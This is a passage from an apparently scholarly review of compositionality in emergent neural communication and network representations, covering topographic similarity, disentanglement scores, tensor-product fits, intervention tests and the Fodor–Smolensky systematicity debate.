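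This is weaker evidence of no relationship than it looks. Most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at this level. I estimate roughly that the tests would detect a true correlation of 0.5 in about one setting in ten. In some settings, no correlation could have appeared. With two attributes of ten values each, for example, agents got every unseen combination wrong, so generalisation scores did not vary.

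Codes can generalise well without scoring high on these measures. In one setting, objects had two attributes with 100 values each, and messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Among the codes with more than 98% accuracy on unseen combinations, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72 and bag-of-symbols disentanglement from 0.03 to 0.4. Conklin's larger networks also kept their accuracy on held-out sentences as topographic similarity fell.

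A high score might still guarantee generalisation even if a low score doesn't prevent it. For each measure, Chaabouni and colleagues took the codes that scored above 0.5 and calculated the share with more than 80% accuracy on unseen combinations. The share was 0.90 for positional disentanglement, 0.50 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 0.11 for topographic similarity. They conclude that positional disentanglement is sufficient for generalisation, which is a little too strong given a share of 0.90. They don't report the share among all codes, so it's hard to tell how much more likely high-scoring codes are to generalise than codes overall.

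The figure of 0.11 pools all the settings, which probably makes topographic similarity look worse than it is. Topographic similarity tends to be higher when the channel is small, and the smallest channels occur only in games with few objects, where agents generalise badly whatever their code. Selecting codes with high topographic similarity may therefore mostly select codes from games with few objects.

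The number of possible objects was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on unseen combinations. More training data explains only part of this. Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from each of three grids, with 100 × 100, 140 × 140 and 200 × 200 combinations, and trained on 90% of them. Accuracy on the remaining 10% fell from 92.7% in the smallest grid to 66.7% and then 22.8% in the largest. In the largest grid, each value occurs with only about a quarter of the values of the other attribute, so the agents have less evidence that the two attributes vary independently.

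### When few combinations are familiar

Rita and colleagues did find a strong link between topographic similarity and generalisation in a much sparser game. The game's objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, giving a million possible objects, and the agents trained on 4,000 of them.

They start by splitting the agents' training loss into two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + E[ D(ρ\*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m)) ].

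The first part is the uncertainty about the object X that remains once the message M is known. It is 0 if every message identifies one object. In the second part, ρ is the receiver's probability distribution over objects, ρ\* is the best possible distribution given the sender's code, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The receiver can reduce this second part by learning the code, and the sender can reduce it by writing messages that the receiver finds easier to interpret.

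In ordinary training, the second part kept falling on the training objects but grew on new ones, so the agents were overfitting to each other. Rita and colleagues therefore reset the receiver after every change to the sender and retrained it for a fixed number of steps. Generalisation and topographic similarity were both highest with between 50 and 250 steps. The receiver learned too little with fewer steps and overfitted with more.

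They also tried ways to limit overfitting that needed less computation, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. To measure generalisation, they trained a fresh receiver on each finished code and calculated the share of attributes it got right on new objects.

| Training of the original receiver | Generalisation | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.64 | 0.24 |
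| Weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Weight decay, no layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Reset, stopped when validation results worsen | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Reset, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Rita and colleagues suggest that the earlier null result arose because ordinary training produces too narrow a range of scores for a correlation to show. That doesn't fit the large game just described, where topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. Accuracy hardly varied there, because so many codes scored close to 100%. Those agents had trained on 90% of all combinations, compared with 0.4% in the game with a million objects, and agents that have seen nearly every combination can do well on the rest even with a disorderly code.

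Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, trained 30 pairs of agents together, without resetting the receiver, on 1% of about 531,000 objects. Topographic similarity ranged only from 0.26 to 0.43, yet its rank correlation with accuracy on unseen objects was 0.83, so the link can be visible even when scores span a narrow range. On average, the agents got 57% of unseen objects entirely right, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which left plenty of room for some codes to do better than others.

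The main text credits the 0.83 correlation to Rita and colleagues, but the appendix reports it as a new result from these 30 pairs. The appendix text gives 0.83 as the rank correlation and 0.81 as the ordinary one, while its table swaps the two. With 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.92.

Accuracy on validation objects predicted generalisation almost as well, with a correlation of 0.75, and its correlation with topographic similarity was 0.57. The three correlations imply a partial correlation of about 0.74 between topographic similarity and generalisation when validation accuracy is held constant, so topographic similarity adds information beyond validation accuracy.

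This doesn't show that orderly codes cause better generalisation. In the experiments with resets, less overfitting could have separately made the codes more orderly and improved generalisation, and in the image games the same technique improved generalisation without raising topographic similarity. The best predictor also varies between studies. Positional disentanglement was the most reliable predictor in the pooled results of Chaabouni and colleagues, but its correlation with generalisation among the 30 pairs was only 0.29.

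### A harder test

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, argue that a random sample of unseen combinations is too easy a test to show the benefits of compositionality. They used the same game with two attributes of 100 values, but made the value 0 rare. The training set contained about 8,800 objects without a 0 and only three with one, namely (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hard test set contained the other 196 objects with a 0.

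One study compared standard recurrent agents with agents that had a modified attention mechanism, which had worked well on a benchmark of compositional generalisation. It ran each design 20 times.

| | Standard agents | Modified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary unseen combinations | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on the hard test set | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |
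| Positional disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.67 | 0.11 |

No run with low scores for both topographic similarity and positional disentanglement succeeded on the hard test set, and several runs with high scores failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation.

The experiment can't show that a high score is necessary for generalisation, because the low scores come mostly from agents that would probably have failed anyway. In a separate experiment, Auersperger and Pecina trained each agent alone on perfectly regular, hand-written messages. The standard receiver got 44% of the hard test set right, while the modified one got 100%. So when a standard pair fails with a low-scoring code, the code may not be the cause. The modified agents hardly ever produced a low-scoring code that could have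 tested the claim, since their positional disentanglement averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

The sample is also small. Even if low-scoring codes succeeded 14% of the time, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no success in 20 runs. Auersperger and Pecina calculated the scores on the same messages they used for the hard test, so a sender that handled 0 erratically would have lowered both the score and the accuracy.

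The mistakes suggest that the hard test measures something besides the ability to recombine parts. Accuracy in each run was typically close to 0, a half or 1, depending on whether the agents could identify a 0 in neither position, one position or both. When they failed, they consistently mistook it for one particular value, whatever the other attribute was. A sender that uses the same symbol for 0 and 7 would produce this pattern. Its messages would be perfectly orderly, but it would not have learned a separate word for a value it had rarely seen. Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge that three examples may be too few for a network, but reply that people can learn from so little.

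### The same code with a different task

*Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) ran a cleaner test of necessity by giving the same receiver different codes, though it used an ordinary random test set. It replaced the sender with a fixed rule and trained only the receiver. Objects had two attributes with 31 values each, and messages had two symbols. The compositional code sent one attribute per symbol. The entangled code sent the attributes' difference and sum, both modulo 31.

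They also varied what the receiver had to output: the two attributes, their difference and sum modulo 31, or the results of some other modular arithmetic. The table gives the results for one of two types of recurrent receiver, averaged over 20 runs.

| Code | Required output | Epochs to learn the training set | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Attributes | 5.3 | 0.97 |
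| Entangled | Attributes | 20.1 | 0.08 |
| Compositional | Difference and sum | 20.1 | 0.06 |
| Entangled | Difference and sum | 5.5 | 0.97 |
| Compositional | Other arithmetic | 30.0 | 0.00 |
| Entangled | Other arithmetic | 26.6 | 0.00 |

Receivers did well when they could copy each symbol to an output, but when they had to do modular arithmetic, they memorised the training set and failed on nearly everything else. The other type of receiver showed the same pattern.

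The scores can account for this reversal if we calculate them from meanings that match the task. The entangled code has a topographic similarity of −0.07 when we describe the objects by their original attributes, and 1 when we describe them by the difference and sum of those attributes. So a score calculated from the input attributes can be a poor guide when the receiver needs something else.

Kharitonov and Baroni's other experiment used points on a plane. One code sent a point's two coordinates, and the other sent the coordinates after rotating the plane by 45 degrees, so that each symbol carried information about both. Receivers had to recover the original coordinates, and they learned and generalised about equally well from both codes. The receiver's final layer is linear, so it can undo a rotation as easily as it can learn the unrotated mapping. Whether entanglement matters therefore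 also depends on what the receiver can easily compute.

They suggest that researchers should perhaps give up compositionality as a goal and aim directly for fast learning and generalisation. Auersperger and Pecina agree that compositionality has no special value apart from a task, but argue that real tasks tend to need the same factors repeatedly. A language is more likely to have a word for *water* than a word for *water and the wind is blowing*, because the first is useful more often. This is a plausible reason to prefer codes with a separate part for each attribute, but neither paper tests it by using one code for several tasks.

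### New receivers and imitators

Chaabouni and colleagues found a much clearer pattern when they trained new receivers on finished codes. For each channel, they ran 30 games, kept the sender-receiver pairs with at least 80% accuracy on unseen combinations, froze each sender and trained three new receivers on its code. They measured learning speed as the area under the curve of training accuracy over time.

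With three-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 100, the rank correlation between topographic similarity and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original size, 0.71 for recurrent receivers with a tenth as many hidden units, and 0.35 for feed-forward receivers. The correlations with the new receivers' accuracy on unseen combinations were 0.79, 0.54 and 0.48, in the same order. Both disentanglement scores gave very similar figures. Across all channels, the highest correlation with learning speed was 0.94, but many of the correlations were weak or not significant when messages had twelve symbols.

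The weaker correlations may not be reliable. The smallest one marked as significant is 0.27, which is the 1% significance threshold for 90 independent results. But three receivers were trained on each of the 30 codes, so the results are not independent. Treating each code as one result raises the threshold to about 0.46. The correlations of 0.7 and above far exceed both thresholds.

In the same game, topographic similarity was a poor predictor of how well the original receivers generalised. This is probably because an original receiver learns alongside its sender and can adjust to an odd code as the code takes shape, whereas a new receiver has to learn a finished code it cannot influence.

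These receivers all had to output the attributes on which the scores were based. In Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment, receivers given that task learned the compositional code in about a quarter of the time they took to learn the entangled code. When the task was to output the difference and sum, the entangled code had the same advantage.

Cheng and colleagues studied imitation, in which a new sender learns to write the same messages as an existing one. Senders whose codes had higher topographic similarity were easier to imitate. The correlation between topographic similarity and the number of passes over the data needed to reach 99% accuracy was −0.65 for new senders and −0.80 for new receivers imitating existing ones. For positional disentanglement, the correlations were only −0.15 and −0.26.

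They also gave a new sender between two and five existing senders to imitate at once. With supervised learning, it learned a roughly even mixture of their codes, but with reinforcement learning it favoured the codes with higher topographic similarity.

Supervised learning heavily penalises a learner for giving a low probability to any message it sees, so the learner spreads its probability over all the codes. Reinforcement learning rewards each matching symbol, so the learner can do well by settling on one code, and the easiest one to learn has an advantage. The preference weakened as the number of codes increased, and also when Cheng and colleagues gave the learner a larger bonus for keeping its output varied.

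### Transmission between generations

If orderly codes are easier to learn, they should also survive better when each generation learns from the last. De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, simulated chains of 50 generations. Meanings and signals were 16-bit strings, so there were 65,536 meanings. Each pupil learned from 320 meaning-signal pairs produced by its tutor and also practised encoding and decoding other meanings by itself. It then tutored the next pupil.

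De Ponte and colleagues scored compositionality by finding, for each bit of the meaning, the signal bit that best predicts it. The score is 1 if every meaning bit has its own signal bit that determines it. They also measured stability, the share of all 65,536 meanings for which pupil and tutor use the same signal. When all meanings were equally frequent, both measures reached their maximum within about 20 generations.

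A learner that only memorised the examples it was taught would reproduce about 0.5% of the language, so a stable language needs a rule that the learner can infer. But the experiment shows only that compositionality and stability rise together in the same chains, and it doesn't compare how well languages that start with different scores persist.

The researchers then made some meanings much more common than others, following Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The languages still became compositional and stable after about 30 generations. The signals for the most frequent meanings were the slowest to become regular, much as *am*, *were* and *are* remain irregular in English. Pupils see these meanings often enough to memorise their signals, which can therefore persist without fitting the rule.

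When the skew applied to individual bits, the chains failed. The most common bit was on in half of the training meanings, the next in a quarter, and so on. Stability stayed near 0, and compositionality fluctuated around 0.4. De Ponte and colleagues conclude that frequency can shape a language's structure only if it applies to units that learners can acquire whole.

The sampling may also explain the failure. With these frequencies, a training meaning has on average about 1.7 bits set to 1, compared with 8 across all 65,536 meanings. The pupils therefore learned from meanings that were nearly all zeros, but the stability score covered the whole set. As with the rare value 0 in the harder test, learners had to use parts in combinations very unlike the ones they had practised.

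### Usefulness outside the game

A code may also be useful to a system that never plays the game. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, trained agents to identify photographs and collected the sender's messages into a text corpus. They trained a language model on this corpus, then on a small amount of text in a human language. Training first on two million symbols of emergent code reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by an average of 24.6% across ten languages, compared with training only on the human-language text.

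The researchers compared 200 snapshots from 20 training runs to find out which codes help most. They correlated three measures with the language model's later performance in Romanian and Hebrew. The translation score in the table measures how well a second model, after brief training, could translate the messages into English captions of the same photographs.

| Measure of the code | Correlation, Romanian | Correlation, Hebrew |
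|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Accuracy in the game | 0.672 | 0.737 |
| Translation score | 0.757 | 0.829 |

Snapshots from the same run are not independent, so these correlations are less certain than they would be with 200 independent data points. Still, the difference between topographic similarity and the other two measures is large. In one setting that Yao and colleagues examined closely, topographic similarity peaked early in training and then fell, while performance in Romanian stayed high.

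They point out that a perfectly disentangled code would be poor training data for a language model, which learns from dependencies between symbols. If one symbol gives the colour and the next gives the shape, and every combination is equally likely, the first symbol does not help predict the second. In photographs, attributes depend on one another (bananas are usually yellow), so even a disentangled code would have some dependencies to learn.

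Another of their experiments suggests that the model benefits mainly from information about which symbols occur together. When they shuffled the symbols within each message before training, the perplexity in Romanian rose from 198 to 211, compared with 265 without any emergent code. In Hebrew it rose from 375 to 383, compared with 446. Training on the shuffled messages therefore gave between 80% and 90% of the original benefit.

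## Whether the system uses the structure that the fit describes

A low tree reconstruction error (TRE) shows that a researcher can imitate a system's outputs by composing parts. The fit uses only those outputs, so it does not show whether the system composes parts internally.

### From a good fit to a mechanism

For the conclusion to hold, all of these have to be true:

1. The fitted parts, composed along the derivations, come close to the system's outputs on the inputs measured.
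2. They would come about as close on the other inputs that the system meets.
3. The system distinguishes the attributes in the derivations, and not other attributes that happen to go with them.
4. The system produces its outputs by combining representations of these attributes, and not by some other route to the same outputs.
5. Whatever receives the outputs responds to the parts, and not only to the wholes.

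TRE tests only item 1. Scoring the fit on withheld combinations tests part of item 2, but only for combinations of the same attributes. A good fit to scenes with two objects is weak evidence about scenes with three, even though the same parts and operation can be used to predict the representations of three-object scenes.

Item 3 can fail because the derivations come from the experimenter. Suppose every circle in a set of images covers more pixels than every square. A sender that uses one letter for large shapes and another for small ones produces the same messages as a sender that tells circles from squares. The fit has a part labelled *circle* and an error of 0 for both senders. A small circle or a large square would distinguish the two senders, but the dataset contains neither.

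Item 4 can fail even if the data are complete and the attributes are right. Three senders could each describe 25 colours and 25 shapes with a colour symbol followed by a shape symbol. The first looks up the message in a table with 625 rows. The second stores one entry for each colour and each shape, and joins the two. The third multiplies the colour's number by 25, adds the shape's number, divides the result by 25, and writes the quotient and the remainder. They all send the same messages, so they have the same TRE and topographic similarity. The table would fail on objects withheld from training, but the other two senders would both handle the new combinations, so a researcher would have to look inside them to find the difference.

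Andreas deliberately leaves item 5 out of his definition. He assumes that a larger system uses the representations for some task, and treats the details of that task as unimportant for the analysis. A layer with random weights can therefore have a TRE of 0 before anything has learned to use its output.

A low TRE is evidence that a representation is approximately functionally compositional, relative to the derivations and composition function that the researcher chose. The fitted parts and the operation together form a general procedure for building the whole, accurate to within the measured error. Van Gelder also requires a procedure that recovers the parts. The fit does not provide one, so researchers have to test for it separately, commonly by training a classifier to predict each attribute from the representation. But a successful classifier is not evidence that the system uses the attribute.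 *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) cites cases where a model fails at a task although its representations contain the information it needs. To find out what a system uses, researchers have to change something and observe how the system's behavior changes.

### Shuffling the symbols

Chaabouni and colleagues did this with the two three-symbol codes described earlier, which scored 0.70 and 0.05 on positional disentanglement. Both codes reach more than 99% accuracy on unseen combinations. The researchers took the messages that the trained receiver had decoded correctly, shuffled the symbols in one or two positions across messages, and gave the shuffled messages to the same receiver. The table shows how often, in percent, the receiver still got each attribute right. Guessing would be right about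 1% of the time, since each attribute has 100 values.

| Positions left intact | Code scoring 0.70, first attribute | Code scoring 0.70, second attribute | Code scoring 0.05, first attribute | Code scoring 0.05, second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 only | 1 | 68 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 only | 89 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 89 | 69 | 31 | 18 |
| 1 and 3 | 100 | 3 | 30 | 25 |
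| 1 and 2 | 1 | 100 | 15 | 20 |

In the code that scored 0.70, when the third symbol is replaced, the receiver can no longer recover the first attribute but recovers the second as well as before. When the first symbol is shuffled, the receiver gets the individual attributes right 89% and 69% of the time, and both right 61% of the time, as expected if the errors were independent. The receiver therefore reads the two attributes from different places in the message.

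The receiver also can't be looking up whole messages. The sender uses at most 10,000 of the million possible messages, so most shuffled messages are new to the receiver, yet it still decodes them predictably.

In the code that scored 0.05, shuffling a single position lowers the receiver's accuracy to 31% or less on each attribute and to 8% or less on both together. Shuffling the symbols within each message ruins this code too, so the receiver depends on their order, although nobody has worked out how.

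Accuracy can collapse like this even when the receiver follows a rule. In Code B (ac, bd, ad, bc), the first letter gives the shape, and the colour depends on both letters together. If we shuffled either letter, a receiver that applied this rule perfectly would get the colour right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Shuffling positions reveals a receiver's use of parts when each position encodes a separate attribute, but it can't distinguish a complicated rule from a memorised list when the receiver needs several symbols at once.

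Shuffling is also a test of the receiver alone. The table would look the same if the sender got its messages from a list.

### Putting the fit in place of the representation

A vector has no symbols to shuffle, so researchers have used the fit itself to intervene. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, trained networks on sequences of one to six digits. A recurrent encoder turned each sequence into a single vector, and a recurrent decoder produced an answer from that vector. In the simplest task, the decoder had to reproduce the sequence.

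Their fit uses an operation that Paul Smolensky proposed for representing symbolic structures in vectors. Each digit has a vector, called a filler, and each place in the structure has a vector, called a role. The tensor product of a filler and a role contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other, and the representation of the whole sequence is the sum of these tensor products.

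For example, let the filler for 5 be (2, 1) and the filler for 4 be (0, 3), with the roles *first* = (1, 0) and *second* = (0, 1). We multiply each filler by its role's first entry, then by its second, and join the results, so 5 in first place becomes (2, 1, 0, 0) and 4 in second place becomes (0, 0, 0, 3). The sequence 5, 4 is their sum, (2, 1, 0, 3), while 4, 5 is (0, 3, 2, 1). Adding the fillers without roles would give both sequences the same vector.

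McCoy and colleagues fitted the fillers, the roles and a final linear map to match the encoder's vectors as closely as possible. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, this is an additive fit with one free vector for each combination of digit and role. The researcher still has to choose the roles, and they tried six schemes:

- the position counted from the left;
- the position counted from the right;
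- both positions together;
- the pair of neighbouring digits;
- the position in a tree that groups the digits;
- the same role for every digit, known as a bag of words because it ignores order.

They then replaced the encoder with the fit and ran the original decoder on the fitted vectors without further training. They call the share of correct answers substitution accuracy. Raw TRE has no fixed scale, a weakness that substitution accuracy avoids because the decoder determines which errors matter. The table gives averages over five runs for recurrent networks that read from left to right.

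| Task | From left | From right | Both positions | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sequence | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The scheme with both positions does best on every task, partly because it is more flexible. It has 21 roles for sequences of up to six digits, while a scheme that counts from one end has only six. It can imitate either one-ended scheme by giving several roles the same vector. But flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because the neighbour scheme has 121 roles and reaches only 0.28 on copying.

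A high substitution accuracy is evidence for a role scheme only if simpler schemes do worse. On sorting, a fit with positions counted from the left reaches 0.90, but the bag of words reaches 0.89. Sorting requires only the number of times each digit occurs, and the network seems to have discarded the order. The left-to-right fit can match the bag of words by making all its roles alike.

A failed fit is also hard to interpret. None of the six schemes worked for a network that read and wrote in both directions, which itself got only 83% of sequences right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the network may use roles they didn't try, a structure that isn't a tensor product, or no reliable method at all.

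McCoy and colleagues also tested four sentence encoders of the time. For each encoder, they trained a classifier on its vectors, froze the classifier, and counted how often it gave the same answer for the fitted vectors. On three language tasks, the classifier's answers matched about as often with the bag of words as with the other schemes. On the fourth, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, structure helped in some cases. For the SPINN encoder, agreement was 76% with tree positions and 58% with the bag of words. They conjecture that these encoders represent the words in a sentence plus some incomplete information about its structure.

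Because substitution replaces the whole vector at once, it can show whether the errors left over by the fit matter to the decoder, but not whether the decoder responds to the parts separately. If the fit had no error, the replacement would be identical to the original, and the decoder would perform just as well no matter how it worked inside.

### Swapping one part for another

A researcher can test individual parts by subtracting one fitted part from a representation and adding another. In Code A, replacing the *a* for blue in ac with the *b* for red gives bc, the message for a red circle. The swap depends only on the difference between the two fitted vectors, which the data determine.

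Soulos and colleagues did this with a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial dataset that pairs commands with action sequences. For example, the command *jump opposite left* means "turn left, turn left, jump". The network got 98.47% of the test commands completely right. Its encoder represented each command as a vector of 100 numbers.

A second network, which they call ROLE, read each command and assigned one of 50 roles to each word to make the tensor-product fit as good as possible. When they replaced the encoder's vectors with the fit, the decoder got 94.83% of commands right with blends of roles, and 92.44% when each word had exactly one role. The best hand-designed scheme, based on neighbouring words, reached 44.00%, and none of the others got above 11%. A researcher who had tried only the hand-designed schemes would have concluded that the network had no compositional representation.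 TRE carries the same risk, because the researcher also supplies its derivations.

Letting a network choose the roles brings back the flexibility that the restriction on composition functions was meant to remove. The role of each word can depend on the rest of the command, so the roles could carry information about the command as a whole. Soulos and colleagues studied the assigned roles and wrote a symbolic procedure that matched ROLE's choices on 98.7% of test commands. Role 30, for example, goes only to the word *and*, and role 8 goes to the last word before *after*. If the roles encoded an arbitrary lookup table, they would be unlikely to follow rules simple enough to write down.

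For the swaps, they took the vector for a command such as *jump opposite left*, subtracted the fitted part for *opposite* and added the one for *around*. The decoder then produced the actions for *jump around left*. If the new word changed the roles of other words, they updated those too. The outputs stayed mostly correct even after a long series of swaps on the same vector. This is much better evidence than a low error that the decoder uses the fitted structure, because changing the parts mostly had the effect on behaviour that the fit predicted.

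How much a swap test adds to the evidence from the fit depends on how close the fit is and on which combination the swap produces. If an additive fit is perfect, taking *blue* out of the vector for a blue circle and adding *red* gives exactly the system's own vector for a red circle, so a decoder that had memorised every vector would pass the test. When the fit is imperfect, a swap shows whether the errors affect the decoder's output. Swaps are most informative when they produce a combination that the decoder has never been given.

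Soulos and colleagues didn't test swaps of *and* or *after*, because either word changes the roles of many others. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the two words that set a command's structure. Their network had also trained on SCAN's simple split, where the test commands resemble the training commands. The fit describes the encoder's final vector, and Soulos and colleagues say it is still unknown how the network's weights turn a command into such a vector (item 4 in the list above).

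Soulos and colleagues also applied the method to the four sentence encoders that McCoy and colleagues had studied. The learned roles usually gave the smallest error, but for most of the encoders a bag of words was nearly as good. Soulos and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of compositional structure in the encoders' vectors.

The ROLE experiments did not include transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because a transformer represents a sentence as one vector per token and ROLE needs a single vector for the whole sentence. Earlier researchers had applied the hand-designed schemes to the vector at BERT's opening marker and found that tree positions fitted it best. These results date from 2019 or earlier and concern small recurrent networks and an early transformer.

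### Similar geometry from different mechanisms

Topographic similarity is even less direct evidence about mechanism than TRE, because it compares only distances. Neuroscientists have argued about this problem in representational similarity analysis, which applies the same method to brains and networks.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, compare two known functions. In one, the similarity of two representations depends on the straight-line distance between the inputs, and in the other it depends on the angle between them. For a set of birds and bicycles, distance and angle vary together, so the two systems have highly correlated geometries. For dogs and aeroplanes in the same space, distance and angle diverge and the correlation is low. The researchers call the false match a mimic effect and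 the dependence on the test set a modulation effect.

They then trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The second network relied entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly with it and near chance without it. The researchers had chosen the pixel positions so that categories with similar representations in the first network had nearby pixels. On images with the pixel, the similarity score between the two networks was close to that between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when they placed the pixels without regard to the first network's geometry.

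They repeated this with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the geometry of these recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately added a matching confound, so the results show that systems with very different mechanisms can get a high score, but not how often this happens in practice. Dujmović and colleagues argue that it is likely with real images because categories form hierarchies. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture alike, so a system that uses only texture can have nearly the same geometry as one that uses only shape.

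If researchers who study emergent codes build their objects from a full grid, every colour occurs with every shape, so a code that describes only colour can't be mistaken for one that describes shape. The grid doesn't prevent confusion with attributes outside it, such as size in the example where the circles were larger than the squares. Photographs don't have this protection.

The opposite error is also possible. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe representations that serve a task equally well but have different geometries. In their simplest case, four neurons respond to directions on a circle, and their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or 0 if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred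 directions by the same angle φ changes the representation, but a linear readout with adjusted weights can still recover every input direction perfectly.

When φ is 0, the inputs north, east, south and west each activate one neuron, and all pairs of representations are equally far apart. When φ is 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally, and neighbouring inputs share one neuron. The vectors all have length 1, so the dot product is ½ for neighbouring inputs and 0 for opposite inputs.

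If we score these with the usual topographic similarity, using the angle between inputs as the meaning distance, the score is undefined at 0 degrees because all the message distances are tied. It is 1 at any angle strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, including 45, because a rank correlation depends only on order. The four inputs make the contrast look especially stark, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth warn that the choice of test inputs can exaggerate or hide such effects. The equivalence also holds only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If north had a special meaning for the system, turning the neurons could matter.

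*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms as the shared one, and that the method doesn't determine which of them matters for recognising objects. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (ICML 2026) reports that small and unrepresentative groups of units can produce similar decoding behaviour, and that standard measures can't show whether two networks have the same circuits or only indistinguishable combined outputs.

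### Whether a part must be present to be a cause

Even when a vector passes all of these tests, philosophers disagree about whether its parts do anything. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge was about systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained it by mental representations that contain their parts, and doubted that networks could explain it in another way. Smolensky offered tensor products as an answer.

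Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, argued that constituents can't explain what a network does if they exist only in the theorist's decomposition. In their view, a system that uses classical constituents produces a physical token of each part whenever it produces the whole, just as anyone who writes P&Q also writes a P. A network that activates a sum of tensor products does not produce its constituents in this way, so those constituents can't cause anything.

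The digit example shows how fine this distinction can be. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sequence 5, 4 was (2, 1, 0, 3), a concatenation whose first two units hold the vector for 5. If the roles are rotated to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the sequence becomes (1.2, −1.8, 1.6, 2.6), and no pair of units holds (2, 1). But 0.6 times the first pair plus 0.8 times the second pair gives exactly (2, 1). The next layer of a network computes weighted sums like this one, so it can read the 5 equally easily from either vector. By Fodor and McLaughlin's criterion, the 5 is present in the first vector and absent from the second. Anyone who finds this arbitrary will side with their opponents, but a defender can answer that in the second network the 5 comes into existence only when the next layer computes it.

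Van Gelder's functional compositionality is one reply. It allows networks to have compositional representations without implementing a classical language of thought. Smolensky separates two levels of description. The activities of single units cause the system's behavior, while the constituents belong to a higher-level description that explains the pattern in the outputs. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini uses this distinction to argue that connectionists can explain systematicity without building a classical system. The exchange continued into the late 1990s, when McLaughlin (1997) gave what he called a partial reply to a paper by Smolensky in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*.

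A good fit gives van Gelder and Smolensky limited support. It is evidence that a description in terms of constituents can be accurate for a network that nobody designed to have them, but it is not evidence about whether the constituents are causes. The swaps on SCAN commands come closer to showing that they are, because changing one constituent changed the output as predicted. Fodor and McLaughlin could still say that the decoder responded to a new total vector, and that only the experimenters handled the constituents separately. Both sides can accept all the data, because they disagree about what counts as a cause. The objection doesn't arise for an emergent code like Code A, because the letter for *blue* is physically in the message.

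Fodor and McLaughlin also argue from what Hadley calls a general principle of nomological necessity, meaning necessity under the laws that govern the system. People's systematicity is no accident, so a good theory should imply it, and it isn't enough that a network can be systematic. Hadley notes that, if this analysis is right, the same objection probably applies to other connectionist systems as well as Smolensky's.

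The fits to trained networks give this argument some support. The same recurrent architecture encoded positions when McCoy and colleagues trained it to copy digits, but not when they trained it to sort them. They conclude that such networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them. A connectionist can reply that people, too, may be systematic because of the tasks they face, but Fodor and McLaughlin wanted an explanation that follows from the architecture.
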